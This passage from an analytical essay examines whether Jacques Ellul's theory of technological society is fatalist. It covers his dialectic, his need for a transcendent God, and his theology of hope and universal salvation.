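The chance of a bad outcome can depend heavily on how likely effective resistance is, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the chance of a bad outcome is 0.95 without effective resistance and 0.3 with it. If the chance of effective resistance is 0.4, the total chance of the bad outcome is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3, which is 0.69. If the chance of effective resistance is only 0.01, the total is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.3, or about 0.94. A strict fatalist would put the chance at 0.95 in both cases, because he thinks resistance makes no difference.

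| Chance of effective resistance (invented) | Total chance of a bad outcome if resistance helps | Total chance if resistance makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.95 |

In the bottom row, Ellul's total is almost the same as a fatalist's, but the two differ on what resistance would achieve. For Ellul, resistance would still cut the risk from 0.95 to 0.3, as in the top row. Raising the chance of resistance by ten percentage points lowers the total by 6.5 points, whether that chance starts at 1% or 40%. So somebody who believed the bottom row would have as much reason to help as somebody who believed the top one, provided that their help raised the chance of resistance by as much.

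Ellul gives many reasons to doubt that it would. One of the most vivid is his account of the cinema. A worker comes home tired from a job that makes no sense to him, and Ellul says that thinking about his life terrifies him. So he goes to the cinema, where for an hour or two he wins the leading lady and kills the villain. People used to dream of a different future, which gave them a reason to want one. In a film, "what ought to change has already changed", and the worker goes home with his discontent used up. In Ellul's account, technique thus weakens people's capacity to resist it. If this happens every evening, the chance of effective resistance is low and probably falling.

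The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the American edition, found a similar argument about ideas in the book. He read it as saying that technique filters out ideas that question its rule, and that critics can't easily get the means to reach a large public. The book's own history fits this argument poorly. Alfred Knopf, a major New York publisher, brought it out even though he privately called the project "Knopf's folly", and it was still in print fifty years later. Ellul could say that readers got the same harmless relief from it as from a rebellious novel, but then he would have to explain why he had called the book an appeal to the individual's sense of responsibility.

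The translator John Wilkinson, in his introduction to Ellul, denied that the theory was technological determinism. He argued that institutions have inertia, as moving bodies do, so in the near future they will probably carry on much as they have in the recent past. He reported Ellul as saying that there are other ways out, "but nobody wants any part of them". This remark neatly distinguishes being unable to change from being unwilling to. The comparison with inertia is less helpful, because inertia keeps a body moving at the same speed and Ellul thought that technique was speeding up.

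Even if nobody wants the other ways out, people could still come to want them. Ellul's definition of technique creates a more serious problem for the condition in his foreword. Effective resistance needs a method that works, and Ellul tends to count any such method as more technique. If he does so without exception, the chance of effective resistance is zero rather than 1%, and no reader can raise it. The condition would then be impossible to meet, and the theory would imply fatalism about society even though Ellul rejected it.

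To answer the charge of fatalism, Ellul has to allow for some action that changes the course of technique without becoming part of it. He told Menninger that such possibilities existed, but in the foreword he says that the present situation contains "not even a beginning of a solution". He writes there that people must transcend technique by an act of freedom, but admits that he does not yet know how, which leaves the critics' objection unanswered.

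Ellul can say that becoming aware of necessity is the first act of freedom, but a person who understands his constraints better is still constrained. Ellul would answer that the course of society is a separate matter from the freedom of a particular person. He asks each reader to resist at work, in the family, and in social and religious life, without waiting for the specialists. A woman who refuses to run her household by the standards of a factory has changed something, even if her refusal has no effect on factories. Ellul was never a fatalist about individuals like her, but his theory comes very close to fatalism about society. Whether it is fatalist depends on the definition of technique.

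### Whether he was exaggerating on purpose

Some of Ellul's admirers think this whole discussion takes him too literally. They have a point, because some of the claims in *The Technological Society* are very hard to believe. Matlack cites Ellul's claims that jazz enslaves people while seeming to liberate them, that Maria Montessori's schools covertly adapt children to society, that sport is a product of industrial cities, whose workers are mechanized enough to be good at it, and that man is caught "like a fly in a bottle". Matlack says that, taken at face value, this is "rotten sociology".

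But he also sets out a kinder reading, in which Ellul deliberately overstates his case. Wilkinson told an interviewer that Ellul reduced everything to absurdity for clarity, and warned in his introduction that the book's "histrionic irony" would drive literal-minded readers mad. Katherine Temple argued in a 1980 essay that Ellul pushed the picture to its logical extreme to show people where their present desires would lead.

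Gill, who knew the theological books well, compares Ellul to a biblical prophet. He thinks Ellul wrote in the heat of passion and exaggerated to provoke a response that might redeem the situation. Ellul says in his study of 2 Kings that when a prophet announces what is coming, "there is no necessity or determination". The best-known case is Jonah, who told Nineveh that it would fall in forty days. He attached no conditions, but the people repented and the city survived. If Ellul was writing in that tradition, his flat predictions of disaster could still be warnings.

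Deliberate exaggeration probably explains the flies and the jazz, but it is a much weaker defence of the central claim that society cannot steer technique. Ellul invited his readers to check his facts and to say whether his conclusions were unwarranted, which would be odd if he was deliberately overstating them. He also described his forecast as an extrapolation, and said that extrapolation was scientific when done with care. If he exaggerated how likely that future was, his estimate was wrong. His defenders can say that he gave his honest estimate of the likely future, or that he made it sound worse than he believed, but they can't say both about the same sentence.

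Ellul also made the "no exit" claim both in the last chapter of *The Technological Society* and in his 1981 remark to *Le Monde*, so he had plenty of time in between to say if he had been exaggerating for effect.

Matlack seems to have dropped the idea. In his later essay for The New Atlantis, he asks whether Ellul exaggerates to shake readers out of their complacency, and answers, "I think not". He suggests instead that society is playing a game called Technique and that Ellul is describing its rules. That is a better defence, because a game's rules don't force anybody to play. But Ellul also thought that nearly everyone was playing and that they were getting better at it. Matlack is sympathetic to Ellul throughout the essay, yet even he concedes that what Ellul calls a probability reads like a virtual certainty. This is partly because Ellul puts the "if" in the foreword and doesn't repeat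 it when he opens the last chapter.

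## Why Ellul thought freedom had to come from outside the system

Ellul thought freedom had to come from God because technique would absorb anything else. His essay "On Dialectic" is the closest he came to explaining how he could say both that technical society has no exit and that people can be free. It was the last chapter of *Jacques Ellul: Interpretive Essays* (1981), and it reappeared almost unchanged in his book *What I Believe*. According to Neville (2008), in *Dialectic as Method in Public Theology*, Ellul told the other contributors to the 1981 book that he had no reply to their criticisms, and he wrote about his method instead.

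### The argument in steps

For Ellul, dialectic is a way of thinking that keeps two opposed things together when ordinary logic would make us drop one. His simplest example, in *Perspectives on Our Age*, is a living body, which develops as the balance shifts between forces that preserve and renew it and forces that destroy it. Ellul thought that opposites work on each other over time until a new situation replaces the old one, rather than blending as black and white do into grey. The new situation soon meets opposition of its own.

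Ellul thought the same was true of societies. He borrowed the phrase "positivity of negativity" from the German philosopher Hegel to mean that opposition is useful. Neville quotes his list of things that go stale without opposition, which includes a church with no heretics and a political party with no rivals. Ellul says such a party will be "satisfied with what it has done thus far" and see no reason to change.

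Add his sociology to this and you get an argument that people need a God, though not yet that there is one. Ellul spread it over the essay and the last of his radio talks and never numbered the steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Life and history need contradiction. A society that nothing contradicts only repeats itself.
2. Technique is becoming a total system. It absorbs whatever arises inside it, including the movements that set out to overthrow it.
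3. So nothing inside the system can go on contradicting it.
4. If history is to continue, the contradiction has to come from outside.
5. Everything human is inside the system already, or technique can bring it inside. Only something transcendent, which does not belong to our world at all, stays outside.
6. So either technique becomes our fate, or a transcendent exists.

Ellul says that our need for a transcendent doesn't prove that God exists, and that he is not yet choosing between the two possibilities. He then supposes that the transcendent is the God of the Bible, who came into the world in Jesus Christ without becoming part of the system.

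Ellul thinks anyone who wants to judge technique needs a fixed point outside it, just as passengers need one outside their train to tell how fast it is going. He rejects human nature as that point because people vary too much from one society to another. He also rejects history, because it allows any interpretation, and Marxism, because technique has already absorbed it. Some intellectuals of his day were looking at modern life through the eyes of the mad, which Ellul calls a "truly desperate" choice.

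Although Ellul was a Christian, he didn't think religion came from outside the system either. He thought that people produce religion naturally, out of anxiety, and that it holds societies together. He counted Maoism as a religion, and described Chinese factories with altars, candles and a portrait of Mao. The God he had in mind was one people can't produce, predict or control.

Ellul also saw belief in God as the alternative to fatalism. Many people reason that if God is all-powerful and foresees everything, nothing we do can change our future. Ellul thought this the worst possible misunderstanding of the Bible, because Israel first knew God as the one who freed it from slavery in Egypt.

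### What Ellul took from Marx, Kierkegaard and Barth

Ellul took the idea of a system that shapes everything inside it from Marx. Marx had said that property was the decisive fact of society. As a young man, Ellul asked himself what Marx would choose if he were alive in the 1930s, and decided that it would be technique. He also kept Marx's concept of alienation, the condition of people who have lost control of their own lives to something outside them. *Primary Influences on Ellul's Dialectical Worldview*, a chapter of a book on Ellul by the philosopher Jacob Van Vleet, describes Ellul's version, in which alienated people can't choose whether to take part in the economic and technical systems, mistake ideology for knowledge, and eventually stop thinking for themselves.

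Marx expected freedom to come from inside history, because capitalism was creating the working class that would overthrow it. Ellul had watched the Popular Front, the Spanish revolution and the French Resistance all fail to produce the new society their supporters wanted. He also accused Marx of the typical nineteenth-century prejudice that each stage of history improves on the one before. Without that belief, the contradictions inside society may not lead to a better one, and if technique absorbs them, they won't lead to a new one at all. Ellul therefore needed God to bring the freedom that Marx had expected from the workers.

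Søren Kierkegaard, the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher, taught Ellul that people have to live with some contradictions because they can't think them away. For Kierkegaard, a human being is both free and bound by necessity, and moves towards one or the other by choosing. Ellul began reading him in about 1933 and told Gill in an interview that Kierkegaard "gets into my heart", while a year of studying Calvin had made him very unhappy. Kierkegaard's influence probably explains why Ellul refused to turn his argument into a proof. Rollison explains in *In other words* that, for Ellul, God's presence is a wager that nobody can deduce from the state of the world.

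Ellul took from the Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth the idea of a God who is "Wholly Other" and whom people know only as far as he reveals himself. He also adopted Barth's sharp distinction between this revelation and religion. Barth showed him how to affirm both God's freedom and the freedom God gives to human beings, where Calvin, in Ellul's opinion, had offered too many answers. But Ellul was not a disciple of Barth, and Rollison says he had trouble with Barth's enormous systematic theology and preferred Kierkegaard's view that existence is a system only for God.

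Ellul took his theory of society from Marx and his faith from the Bible. People often asked why he didn't combine them, and part of the reason is that he had already tried. According to Gill, Ellul spent the mid-1930s wondering whether he could be both a Marxist and a Christian. By 1938 he had chosen Christianity, because in every attempt to combine the two, Marxism had displaced the faith. He continued to use Marx's analysis of society without accepting Marxism as a creed.

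Ellul's own argument also gave him a reason for keeping theology and sociology apart. A God who served as one part of a social theory would be inside the system with everything else and couldn't contradict it. So Ellul used each discipline to criticise the other. Neville reports that he used sociology to sort out which parts of theology were timely. He used theology to remind sociologists that a human being is more than the part they study.

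### Two books about politics

*The Politics of God and the Politics of Man* is Ellul's theological counterpart to *The Political Illusion*, his book on how little politicians can change. It is a study of 2 Kings, the biblical book about the later kings of Israel and Judah and the prophets who challenged them.

In the passages Gill quotes, the prophet understands what a politician wants better than the politician does, and tells him so. He also announces what God intends, but he "does not bring any solution or engage in any action", and the king still has to decide. The king and God both act freely, and the prophet shows how their actions are related.

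A story in 2 Kings fits Ellul's argument well. An Aramean army has surrounded Samaria, and the people are starving. The king has no plan left and wants to behead the prophet Elisha, who announces that flour will be cheap by the next day. That night the besiegers hear what they take for a great army and run away. Four lepers, who expect to die wherever they are, walk to the camp and find it full of food. Nobody in the city could have broken the siege, but someone still had to go out to discover that it had ended.

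A person who reads only *The Political Illusion* sees how little freedom Ellul thought politicians had, but not his hope that freedom could come from outside the system. His study of 2 Kings shows that he didn't think the future depended only on what ministers could do. It can't show that a French minister in 1965 had more room to act than Ellul had allowed him, because the kings of Israel didn't have a modern civil service.

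Neville sensibly concludes that Ellul's theological and non-theological series criticise each other as wholes, and that matching individual books matters less. Van Vleet writes in *The Skeleton Key*, the introduction to his book, that Ellul wrote a theological counterpart to every one of his non-theological works. But according to Neville, Ellul said he had consciously planned only *The Ethics of Freedom* in this way. He agreed that *Hope in Time of Abandonment* had "answered in advance" *The Technological System*, published five years later, but only after a reader pointed this out in a letter.

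### Whether the critics read only half the work

In "On Dialectic," Ellul also complained that nobody was using his sociological and theological studies together. His defenders' main reply to the charge of fatalism builds on this complaint. In *The Skeleton Key*, Van Vleet compares the two sets of studies to the two rails a train needs to move, an image Ellul liked. He says that Mumford, who called Ellul's work fatalistic, and Feenberg, who called it pessimistic and deterministic, considered only the sociology. The same was true of the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, whose cabin contained several of Ellul's books but none of the theological ones.

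Van Vleet credits Gill with making the same claim in 1988. In an earlier essay, Gill had written that, for a reader of the whole body of work, Ellul "takes everything away" through both his sociology and his reading of the Bible, until no exits remain, and then gives it all back in *The Ethics of Freedom*. Ellul likewise thought Kierkegaard had to be read as a whole. Sarah Pike Cabral, in a chapter on Ellul's debt to Kierkegaard, quotes a preface in which he says that a reader must read everything or understand nothing, because the meaning lies mostly in the links and contradictions between the texts.

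The defence works against anyone who says that Ellul himself believed there was no way out. But Van Vleet also concedes that people who read only the books on technology will most likely agree with Mumford and Feenberg. Half of the work therefore looks fatalist when read alone, and the case against fatalism depends on whether the other half corrects it.

Readers also had some excuse, because until *Theology and Technique* came out after Ellul's death, they had to make most of the connections between the two lines of work themselves, with the help of a few essays and interviews. Christian Roy, who translated the book into English, wrote in the Ellul Forum (2019) that he was struck by how explicitly it intertwines the two.

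Reading both halves of Ellul's work doesn't answer every complaint. Robert Wauzzinski, in *Technological Pessimism*, introduces Ellul as a Christian but still classes him as a pessimist, meaning someone who judges technology's place in our lives negatively overall. Ellul expected God to use human works, including technique, in building the New Jerusalem, but that hope concerns the end of history and doesn't make his judgment of technique in the present any less negative.

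### Whether the system is really total

The first step of the argument is weaker than it sounds. Ellul says that a society without contradiction only repeats itself, but he also says that technique grows ever faster and transforms everything it touches, which is hard to call repetition. He could reply that technique keeps changing in the same direction, so that each year brings more methods but no new purposes. That reply is fair, but it means that by "history" he means a change of direction, and bodies and political parties are poor evidence for a law about that. Neville also doubts Ellul's belief that every such change comes through an explosive crisis, because people sometimes change each other's minds in a friendly conversation.

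The claim that technique absorbs everything is more important, and easier to doubt. People still paint, argue with their governments, and sit up all night with a sick friend. Ellul knew this. He had conceded in *The Technological System* that society and the technical system are not the same thing, and in the radio talks he says there will always be gaps, or "free play between the parts of the mechanism". He describes highly qualified doctors who had come to think many of their own laboratory tests were useless. If doctors can do that, some opposition to technique can start inside society, and we don't need anything from outside the world to explain it.

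Ellul's best answer is that something can survive alongside technique without contradicting it. Spending a night with a sick friend doesn't change how the hospital runs. If the friend's family started an effective campaign to change the hospital, Ellul would count that as technique too. He says that only the transcendent "guarantees" freedom.

But this answer changes the claim from "nothing inside the system escapes" to "nothing inside the system is certain to escape for good". The either/or no longer follows, because people could also resist without any guarantee, sometimes win, and have to start again. Ellul describes God's liberation in much the same way, as something "always begun anew".

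His comparison with the train also confuses the need for a standard to judge the system with the need for the power to change it. You need an outside point to measure a train's speed, but that point won't help you stop the train. An atheist who hates cruelty has a standard for judging a factory farm, and may still be unable to close it. Ellul is more convincing when he says that people need power they don't have than when he says that they need God to criticise.

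Ellul saw that the same reasoning threatens the churches. He thought that the American evangelist Billy Graham ran his campaigns as a political organisation would, and that scholars who analysed the Bible with the methods of structural linguistics were destroying its meaning. If technique absorbs the message before it reaches the hearers, it is hard to see how the message could free them. Ellul would answer that God is distinct from the organisation that talks about him, and speaks when he chooses. But the person who hears God still lives within the society, with a job and taxes to pay, so if that person acts freely, something inside the society has escaped after all. Ellul would accept this and say that the freedom came from outside, but a sociologist couldn't distinguish it from ordinary stubbornness.

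### What is left for an unbeliever

Ellul accepted the explanation given by Marx and the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach that people invent gods because they feel a lack. He therefore held that our need for God is no evidence that God exists. If he had argued from that need to God's existence, he would have been inventing a god in the same way.

The argument therefore leaves readers with a choice between fate and the transcendent, but gives them no reason to think that the transcendent is real or, if it is, that it cares about us. Ellul has to rely on his faith in the Bible for a God who frees people. A reader who accepts his sociology and agrees that these are the only two options, but does not share his faith, can only conclude that technique is our fate.

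Some of his remarks suggest that he accepted this result. Gill quotes him as saying, about building a new kind of daily life, that "Christians are absolutely the only ones who can attempt it". Ellul also recalled believing that only the strength of the Holy Spirit could end the crisis of civilization. So he spent fifteen years trying to turn the French Reformed Church into a force that could change society, and reached its National Council. By his own account he failed, because the members were attached to their traditions and indifferent to change. This was a small test in one country, but the church members, who were supposed to have access to something outside the system, did not do noticeably better than the socialists.

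Ellul did offer unbelievers something. He thought Christians had a duty to make governments and bureaucracies less rigid so that people could make their own decisions again, religious or not. An atheist whose town escapes a rigid planning scheme is freer, whatever the motives of the neighbours who fought it. Ellul also believed that God would save everyone in the end. But both ideas leave unbelievers relying on other people to act, or on God at the end of time. He offered them more in his 1964 foreword, where he listed an awakening of large numbers of people separately from an act of God and didn't say that they had to believe anything.

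*The future (and the now) according to Jacques Ellul* (2012) compares Ellul's dialectic with the organisation theorist Karl Weick's idea of mindfulness, and finds in it a difficult way forward through self-criticism, humility, and mastery of greed and the fear of freedom. On this reading, Ellul is less fatalistic than his critics say. This may well be good advice, and anybody can follow it. But if it works without God, Ellul was wrong to say that only the transcendent lets us escape, and if it doesn't, his theory is as fatalist for unbelievers as the critics said.

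The way to avoid this dilemma is to say that God also frees people who don't know he has. That would suit Ellul's belief in universal salvation, and it would let an atheist's resistance count as real. It would also mean that unbelievers should resist, since they can't know beforehand that they are unable to.

### Whether the two halves affect each other

Suppose God frees people, as Ellul believed. If this changes how society develops, the sociological claim that nothing can change that development is false. If it doesn't, free people live in the same closed society as before, and the fatalism about society remains.

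Ellul's usual reply was that some contradictions disappear when people live them. His example is St Paul, who tells Christians both that God's grace has already saved them and that they must work for their salvation. A person who feels safe in God's love may work harder because of it, even though the two claims look absurd together. In the same way, Ellul says that acting like free people "means nothing in a free setting". The freedom he describes is a struggle against constraints, and Christians can learn from his sociology what those constraints are.

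That is a good account of how someone could live with both halves, but it doesn't settle whether society can change course. That is a question of fact, and on it the two halves do seem to contradict each other. Ellul says that faith "alters reality". If so, the most charitable reading is that his sociology describes what happens where this freedom is missing. Gill gives this reading some support by quoting Ellul as saying that forces act on man but do not make up "the totality of his universe". The two halves are then consistent, but "no exit" has to be weakened to "no exit that a sociologist can see".

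Interpreters disagree about whether Ellul kept the balance between his sociology and his theology. Temple (1976), in *The Task of Jacques Ellul*, read both series of books through Ellul's understanding of the two realms, a Christian doctrine that distinguishes God's rule over the world from his rule through the gospel. This reading preserves both, though Ellul always insisted that he had not created two separate domains. Jean-Marc Berthoud is more critical. According to a synopsis of his book at Blackwell's, Ellul's Marx-inspired sociology came to dominate and his Christian thought became more and more fanciful. Berthoud sees Barth's dialectic as an irrational way of hiding the conflict between the two.

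Gervais (2012), in *Temporalité et transcendance dans la pensée de Jacques Ellul*, reads Ellul as denying that humanity makes progress and placing both the origin and the end of history with God. That relieves people of final responsibility for how history turns out. Gervais thinks this makes the present more valuable and political action more radical, and he connects it with Ellul's sympathy for anarchism. People who don't have to save the world can oppose power without first working out whether they will win. Like a fatalist, Ellul thought the outcome was out of our hands, but he believed it was in God's hands, and he based what he called hope on God's promise.

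## What Ellul meant by hope

Ellul explained his idea of hope most fully in *Hope in Time of Abandonment* (1972), whose French title means "forgotten hope". He had wanted for years to write about God turning away from the modern world. According to the publisher's description on the bookseller Heinen's website, when he finally began, he found himself writing about hope instead, although his view of society hadn't changed. A French anthology of 2026 reprints the book with *The Technological System*, which makes it easier to read his diagnosis and his hope together.

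### A hopeless society and a silent God

The book begins with the symptoms of a society that has lost hope. *A Society Without Hope* (2012), a blog post about the book, lists four. People who feel trapped by technology and rigid institutions turn to magic and the occult. They scorn their enemies, which means trying to destroy them inwardly as well as defeat them. They suspect everyone of ulterior motives. They deride one another, as when the young mock the old or journalists mock politicians. Ellul thought only technology escaped this mockery, because people can't match its power or precision and blame themselves instead.

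These impressions are easy to dispute. Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times* mocks the assembly line, and suspicion can be healthy. Gill, in his introduction to *Hope in Time of Abandonment*, names Marx, Nietzsche and Freud as the main sources of the modern habit of suspicion, and Ellul himself had learned from Marx to look for what a society hides from itself. Ellul's more interesting claim is that hope disappears quietly, because technology dazzles people so much that they hardly notice the loss. They don't cry for help because they can't think of anyone who would hear.

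Ellul believed that people had lost hope because God had gone silent. This made their situation much worse, since he thought only a transcendent God could free them from technique. Some theologians of the 1960s had announced that God was dead. According to a review of the book on Christianity Today's page *Who Speaks for Christianity in Your Library?*, Ellul thought they had noticed something real but misdiagnosed it. God was alive but had turned his back on a faithless age. He might still speak to particular people, but he was absent from the history of their societies. In a passage from *What I Believe*, which Plough reprinted as *A God Incognito*, Ellul says that God comes to people in their weakness. The rich and powerful West already has its reward, so God keeps quiet there, though still present in secret.

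An atheist could look at the same society as Ellul and conclude that no God had ever spoken. Ellul couldn't tell by observation whether God was silent or didn't exist. He relied on having heard God speak before, without which the silence would have meant nothing to him.

Ellul also makes it hard to say what is special about God's silence in the present. Chastenet, in the Ellul Forum (2019), quotes an interview in which Ellul points out that the Old Testament covers about 1,400 years in seven or eight hundred pages, so God has never said very much. If God is normally silent, technological society may not have caused his silence today.

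### Hope as a complaint to God

For Ellul, hope is how people respond to God's silence. "When God is silent, he has to be made to talk," he writes, in a passage that Bill Tammeus quotes in the National Catholic Reporter's *Hope*. People can plead or lament, but they can also accuse God of not acting as he said he would. Ellul admits that this is, in a sense, blasphemous. Hope "appeals to God against God" because people use God's promises to object to what he is doing now.

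Psalm 44 is a good example of the hope Ellul had in mind. Israel's armies have lost, and the people insist that they have kept faith with God and tell him to wake up. In a 2023 essay for the Ellul Forum, the theologian Charles Ringma places Ellul in this tradition and calls his kind of hope a provocation.

It is less clear that modern people have the right to complain. Chastenet says God's silence means that we are rejecting him, not that he is rejecting us. In that case, we would be blaming God for a silence we caused. According to Ringma, Ellul's answer is that we don't necessarily have to repent before we call on God. God made his promise out of love, without waiting for people to deserve it, so they can hold him to it even when the silence is their own fault.

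This kind of hope differs sharply from fatalism in one respect, because a person who complains to God thinks that God could act differently, whereas a fatalist has no reason to complain to anyone. But the complaint is meant to change what God does, so Ellul still has to explain what it changes in the world.

### Hope against optimism

Ellul made near opposites of the two French words for hope, *espoir* and *espérance*, which most French speakers treat as synonyms. Chastenet explains that *espoir* is the feeling that the worst can still be avoided, while *espérance* begins when the worst is certain. *Espérance* means trusting God's promise when nothing in the situation supports it, and Ellul called it "the passion for the impossible". He praises *espérance* and attacks *espoir*, but English translators have only one word for both.

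Ellul calls *espoir*, or ordinary hope, "the curse of man", and Chastenet suggests, in explaining him, that it helped make the genocide of the Jews possible. The reasoning is presumably that people who expected the danger to pass did not flee or fight while they could. No doubt some people did think that way, but many had nowhere to go. Ellul's own conduct also counts against his view. In 1943 he helped the Hertz family hide because the worst could still be avoided, and ordinary hope of that sort was the right kind to have.

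His distinction works better as a criticism of people who use hope as a reason to do nothing. A smoker who hopes to avoid getting sick, for example, will probably keep smoking. Ellul thought modern people trusted progress in much the same way.

Two of Ellul's contemporaries had offered slogans for living in a bad time. The Catholic philosopher Emmanuel Mounier recommended "tragic optimism", and the Swiss Protestant writer Denis de Rougemont preferred "active pessimism". Ellul rejected both because he regarded optimism and pessimism as passing human feelings. He accepted only the "pessimism of hope", which means expecting things to go badly, as far as one can judge from the facts, and trusting God anyway.

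The two halves of that formula don't conflict, because only one is a forecast. Somebody who puts the chance of disaster at 94% can have *espérance* without changing that estimate. But this also means that if Ellul's sociology was wrong about how likely disaster was, becoming more hopeful in his sense wouldn't have helped him find out.

The claim that hope begins when the worst is *certain* raises a more serious difficulty. In his 1964 foreword, Ellul had called disaster only probable and allowed that people could prevent it. A reader who believed him would have good reason for ordinary hope. The two accounts are consistent only if "certain" means certain as far as anyone can see, before God or an unexpected human decision changes the situation.

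### Despair first

Kierkegaard strongly influenced Ellul's belief that hope comes through despair. In *The Sickness unto Death* (1849), Kierkegaard describes despair as a sickness that almost everyone has and few people notice. A cheerful person who doesn't know he is in despair is further from a cure than someone who knows he is. He says the cure is faith, which is tested when someone has run out of human possibilities and has to decide whether he believes that everything is possible for God.

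Ellul described something similar in his own life. According to Gill, his research on society and his personal troubles pushed him towards despair, and hope came when he had nothing left to cling to. Chastenet sums up the idea with a line from the novelist Georges Bernanos, who said that to hope in what does not deceive, "one should first despair of all that deceives".

This gives Ellul's gloomy sociology a purpose. If people expect elections or the next invention to save them, he wants to take those hopes away so that they will look for a better one. But he can't be sure they will find it. Kierkegaard knew that some people hold on to their despair and are even proud of it, and a reader who stops after *The Technological Society* has seen the false hopes taken away without being offered the better one.

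The method also depends on the first hopes being false. A patient who gives up on a quack remedy may go to a doctor and recover, but giving up on a drug that works half the time would be a serious mistake. Trade unions were like that drug, imperfect but useful, and a worker who despaired of them in 1890 would have been wrong.

### Waiting, prayer and realism

Ellul says that a hopeful person waits, prays and is realistic. Waiting means not demanding instant answers or accepting a substitute just because God is slow. Ellul calls it "wide-awake waiting", like that of a guard on night duty rather than a passenger asleep in a station.

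Prayer, for Ellul, is the argument with God he has already described, and he expected it to have results. In *Presence in the Modern World* he says that prayer should have been the decisive weapon against Hitler. He argues that Christians trusted in arms instead, so they won the war while Hitler's spirit spread through the world. He grants that the fighting was also necessary. Nobody can check whether more prayer would have produced a better peace, but the example shows that he saw prayer as a way of acting, not a consolation for people who can't act.

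Realism means looking at the world without comforting yourself. Gill describes how Ellul compared society to an ocean, with the daily news as the waves on the surface and metaphysics as the still water at the bottom. Ellul wanted people to study the currents in between, which move so slowly that they are easy to miss but are strong enough to carry a ship off course. His studies of technique and propaganda are about such currents. By his own account, then, writing these bleak books was part of hoping, and a Christian who refused to read them because they were depressing would be short of hope.

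A book's bleakness doesn't make it accurate. A realist has to notice good news too, and Ellul was much quicker to notice new forms of control than improvements such as a shorter working day.

Gill adds that Ellul saw hope as a decision that a person makes in the present, not as a virtue in Aristotle's sense, which is a habit that grows stronger with practice. This probably explains why he says so little about how to become more hopeful, since people can't train themselves to make a decision of this kind.

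### Acting in view of the end

Ellul believed that the kingdom of God has to come from God. He didn't share the belief, which many people call hope, that history is heading somewhere good. In *Presence in the Modern World* he warns Christians against thinking that steady progress will bring them to the kingdom, or that the right set of reforms will create the order God wants. In his view, every reform is temporary and spoiled by sin.

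He came back to this idea in *Apocalypse*, his study of the book of Revelation, and in his poetry. Moritz (2018), in *Jacques Ellul's Apocalypse in Poetry and Exegesis*, describes a beggar in the poem *Oratorio* who keeps knocking but is repeatedly overlooked. Moritz says that for Ellul the end is a person who is always coming towards us, rather than a goal or a place. We can open the door to such a person but can't make progress towards them.

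Ellul thought Christians should live now as citizens of the kingdom that hasn't arrived. In his introduction to the second French edition of *Presence in the Modern World*, Bernard Rordorf called them "bearers of the end that God desires". Ellul thought this made them the only real revolutionaries, because everyone else accepted existing facts as the final authority. His example was the atomic bomb. People asked who should control it and whether to use the new energy for war or peace, but he said nobody asked whether pursuing it at all was good or evil. Someone who judges the present by the kingdom can ask that, but Ellul thought Marxists couldn't, because they had chosen to obey tomorrow's facts instead of today's.

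He exaggerates here. Some of the scientists who built the bomb did ask that question, though most of them asked it late. But he is right that a person needs some standard besides the facts to refuse a fact.

Ellul thinks Christians should try to make the world "tolerable", not turn it into a paradise. They may support socialists at one time and liberals at another. He offers them three tests for any policy: how it looks from the perspective of the kingdom, whether it agrees with God's work to bring the kingdom about, and whether they can use it for God's glory. Two devout Christians could apply all three to the same tax bill and vote on opposite sides, so the tests are neither precise nor practical, though Ellul says they are as precise and practical as can be.

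Ellul also tells Christians to act as if each moment were the last. He must have meant that they should take each moment that seriously, not that they should stop making plans. Someone who took the advice literally might forgive his brother but would never plant an orchard. Ellul himself spent years trying to protect the Aquitaine coast, which makes sense only if there is going to be a future.

### Romans 8 and the salvation of everyone

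Ellul traced his hope to the eighth chapter of Paul's letter to the Romans. In *How I Discovered Hope*, a 1980 essay that the Ellul Forum reprinted in 2020, he says he had read the chapter many times before it suddenly struck him as God's own word. That experience became one of the steps in his conversion.

Ellul found three things in it. Paul says that Christ frees people from the law of sin and death. Ellul took that law to include everything that conditions us, from biology to dictatorship, and added that we keep losing this freedom and have to receive it again. Paul also says that the whole creation suffers because of human sin and is waiting for release. Ellul concluded that he couldn't be saved alone, and he said this text led him into politics. Finally, Paul says that nothing can separate us from God's love. Ellul reasoned that if God is love and almighty, nothing can take anyone out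 of that love. He therefore believed that God would save all people, animals and things.

According to Chastenet, Ellul also argued that if God condemned even one person, Jesus would have died in vain. Ellul didn't entirely rule out hell. He called it a "possible impossibility", because God can do anything but a loving God would not send anyone there. He still believed in a last judgment, in which God sorts through each life and decides what to keep, finding gold or marble in some lives and only wood or straw in others.

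Many Christians would deny that God's love means everyone will be saved, because they think a loving God might let people refuse him for ever. Ellul comes close to their view in *A God Incognito*, where he says that God respects his creatures enough to let them choose their own destiny. But if everyone is guaranteed salvation, that choice matters less than he suggests.

### Whether anything we do matters

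Universal salvation seems to bring back the idle argument. If God will bring about the right end and save everyone, he will do so whether or not anybody campaigns, votes or prays, so there is no point in doing any of them.

Ellul addressed this problem directly in "Meditation on Inutility", the last part of *The Politics of God and the Politics of Man* (1966), which the Ellul Forum reprinted in 2023. He goes through the things God asks people to do, beginning with Adam's work in Eden, where everything already grew by itself, and continuing with good works, prayer, wisdom and preaching. He calls each of them God's command "and yet a useless service". If the kings and prophets of 2 Kings had done nothing, he writes, "nothing would have been different in the facts", and Israel and Judah would still have gone into exile.

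This passage, from one of his theological books, is the most fatalist in any of the books discussed so far. It covers ordinary history as well as the last day. It contradicts his foreword of two years earlier and *Presence in the Modern World*, where he wrote that no particular outcome is ever "a rigorous necessity" and that our choices tip the balance. Critics who took his defenders' advice and read the theological books would find a stronger case here for calling him a fatalist than they had before.

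Ellul still thought people should act. He says they may call their work useless only after they have done it, because saying so beforehand is just an excuse. In his view, they should act because God has loved them, and not to get results. Anyone who works only for results has to do whatever produces them, which is how people come under the control of technique, so for Ellul a useless act is a free one. He says that if nobody prayed or did good works, history would look much the same, but it would lack freedom, which gives human life its only possible meaning.

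That may satisfy someone who wonders whether his own life has a point, but it offers much less to the people he might help. Ellul includes overcoming hunger among the results that should not be our reason for acting. But a hungry person cares whether the food arrives, just as the Hertz family needed papers that worked.

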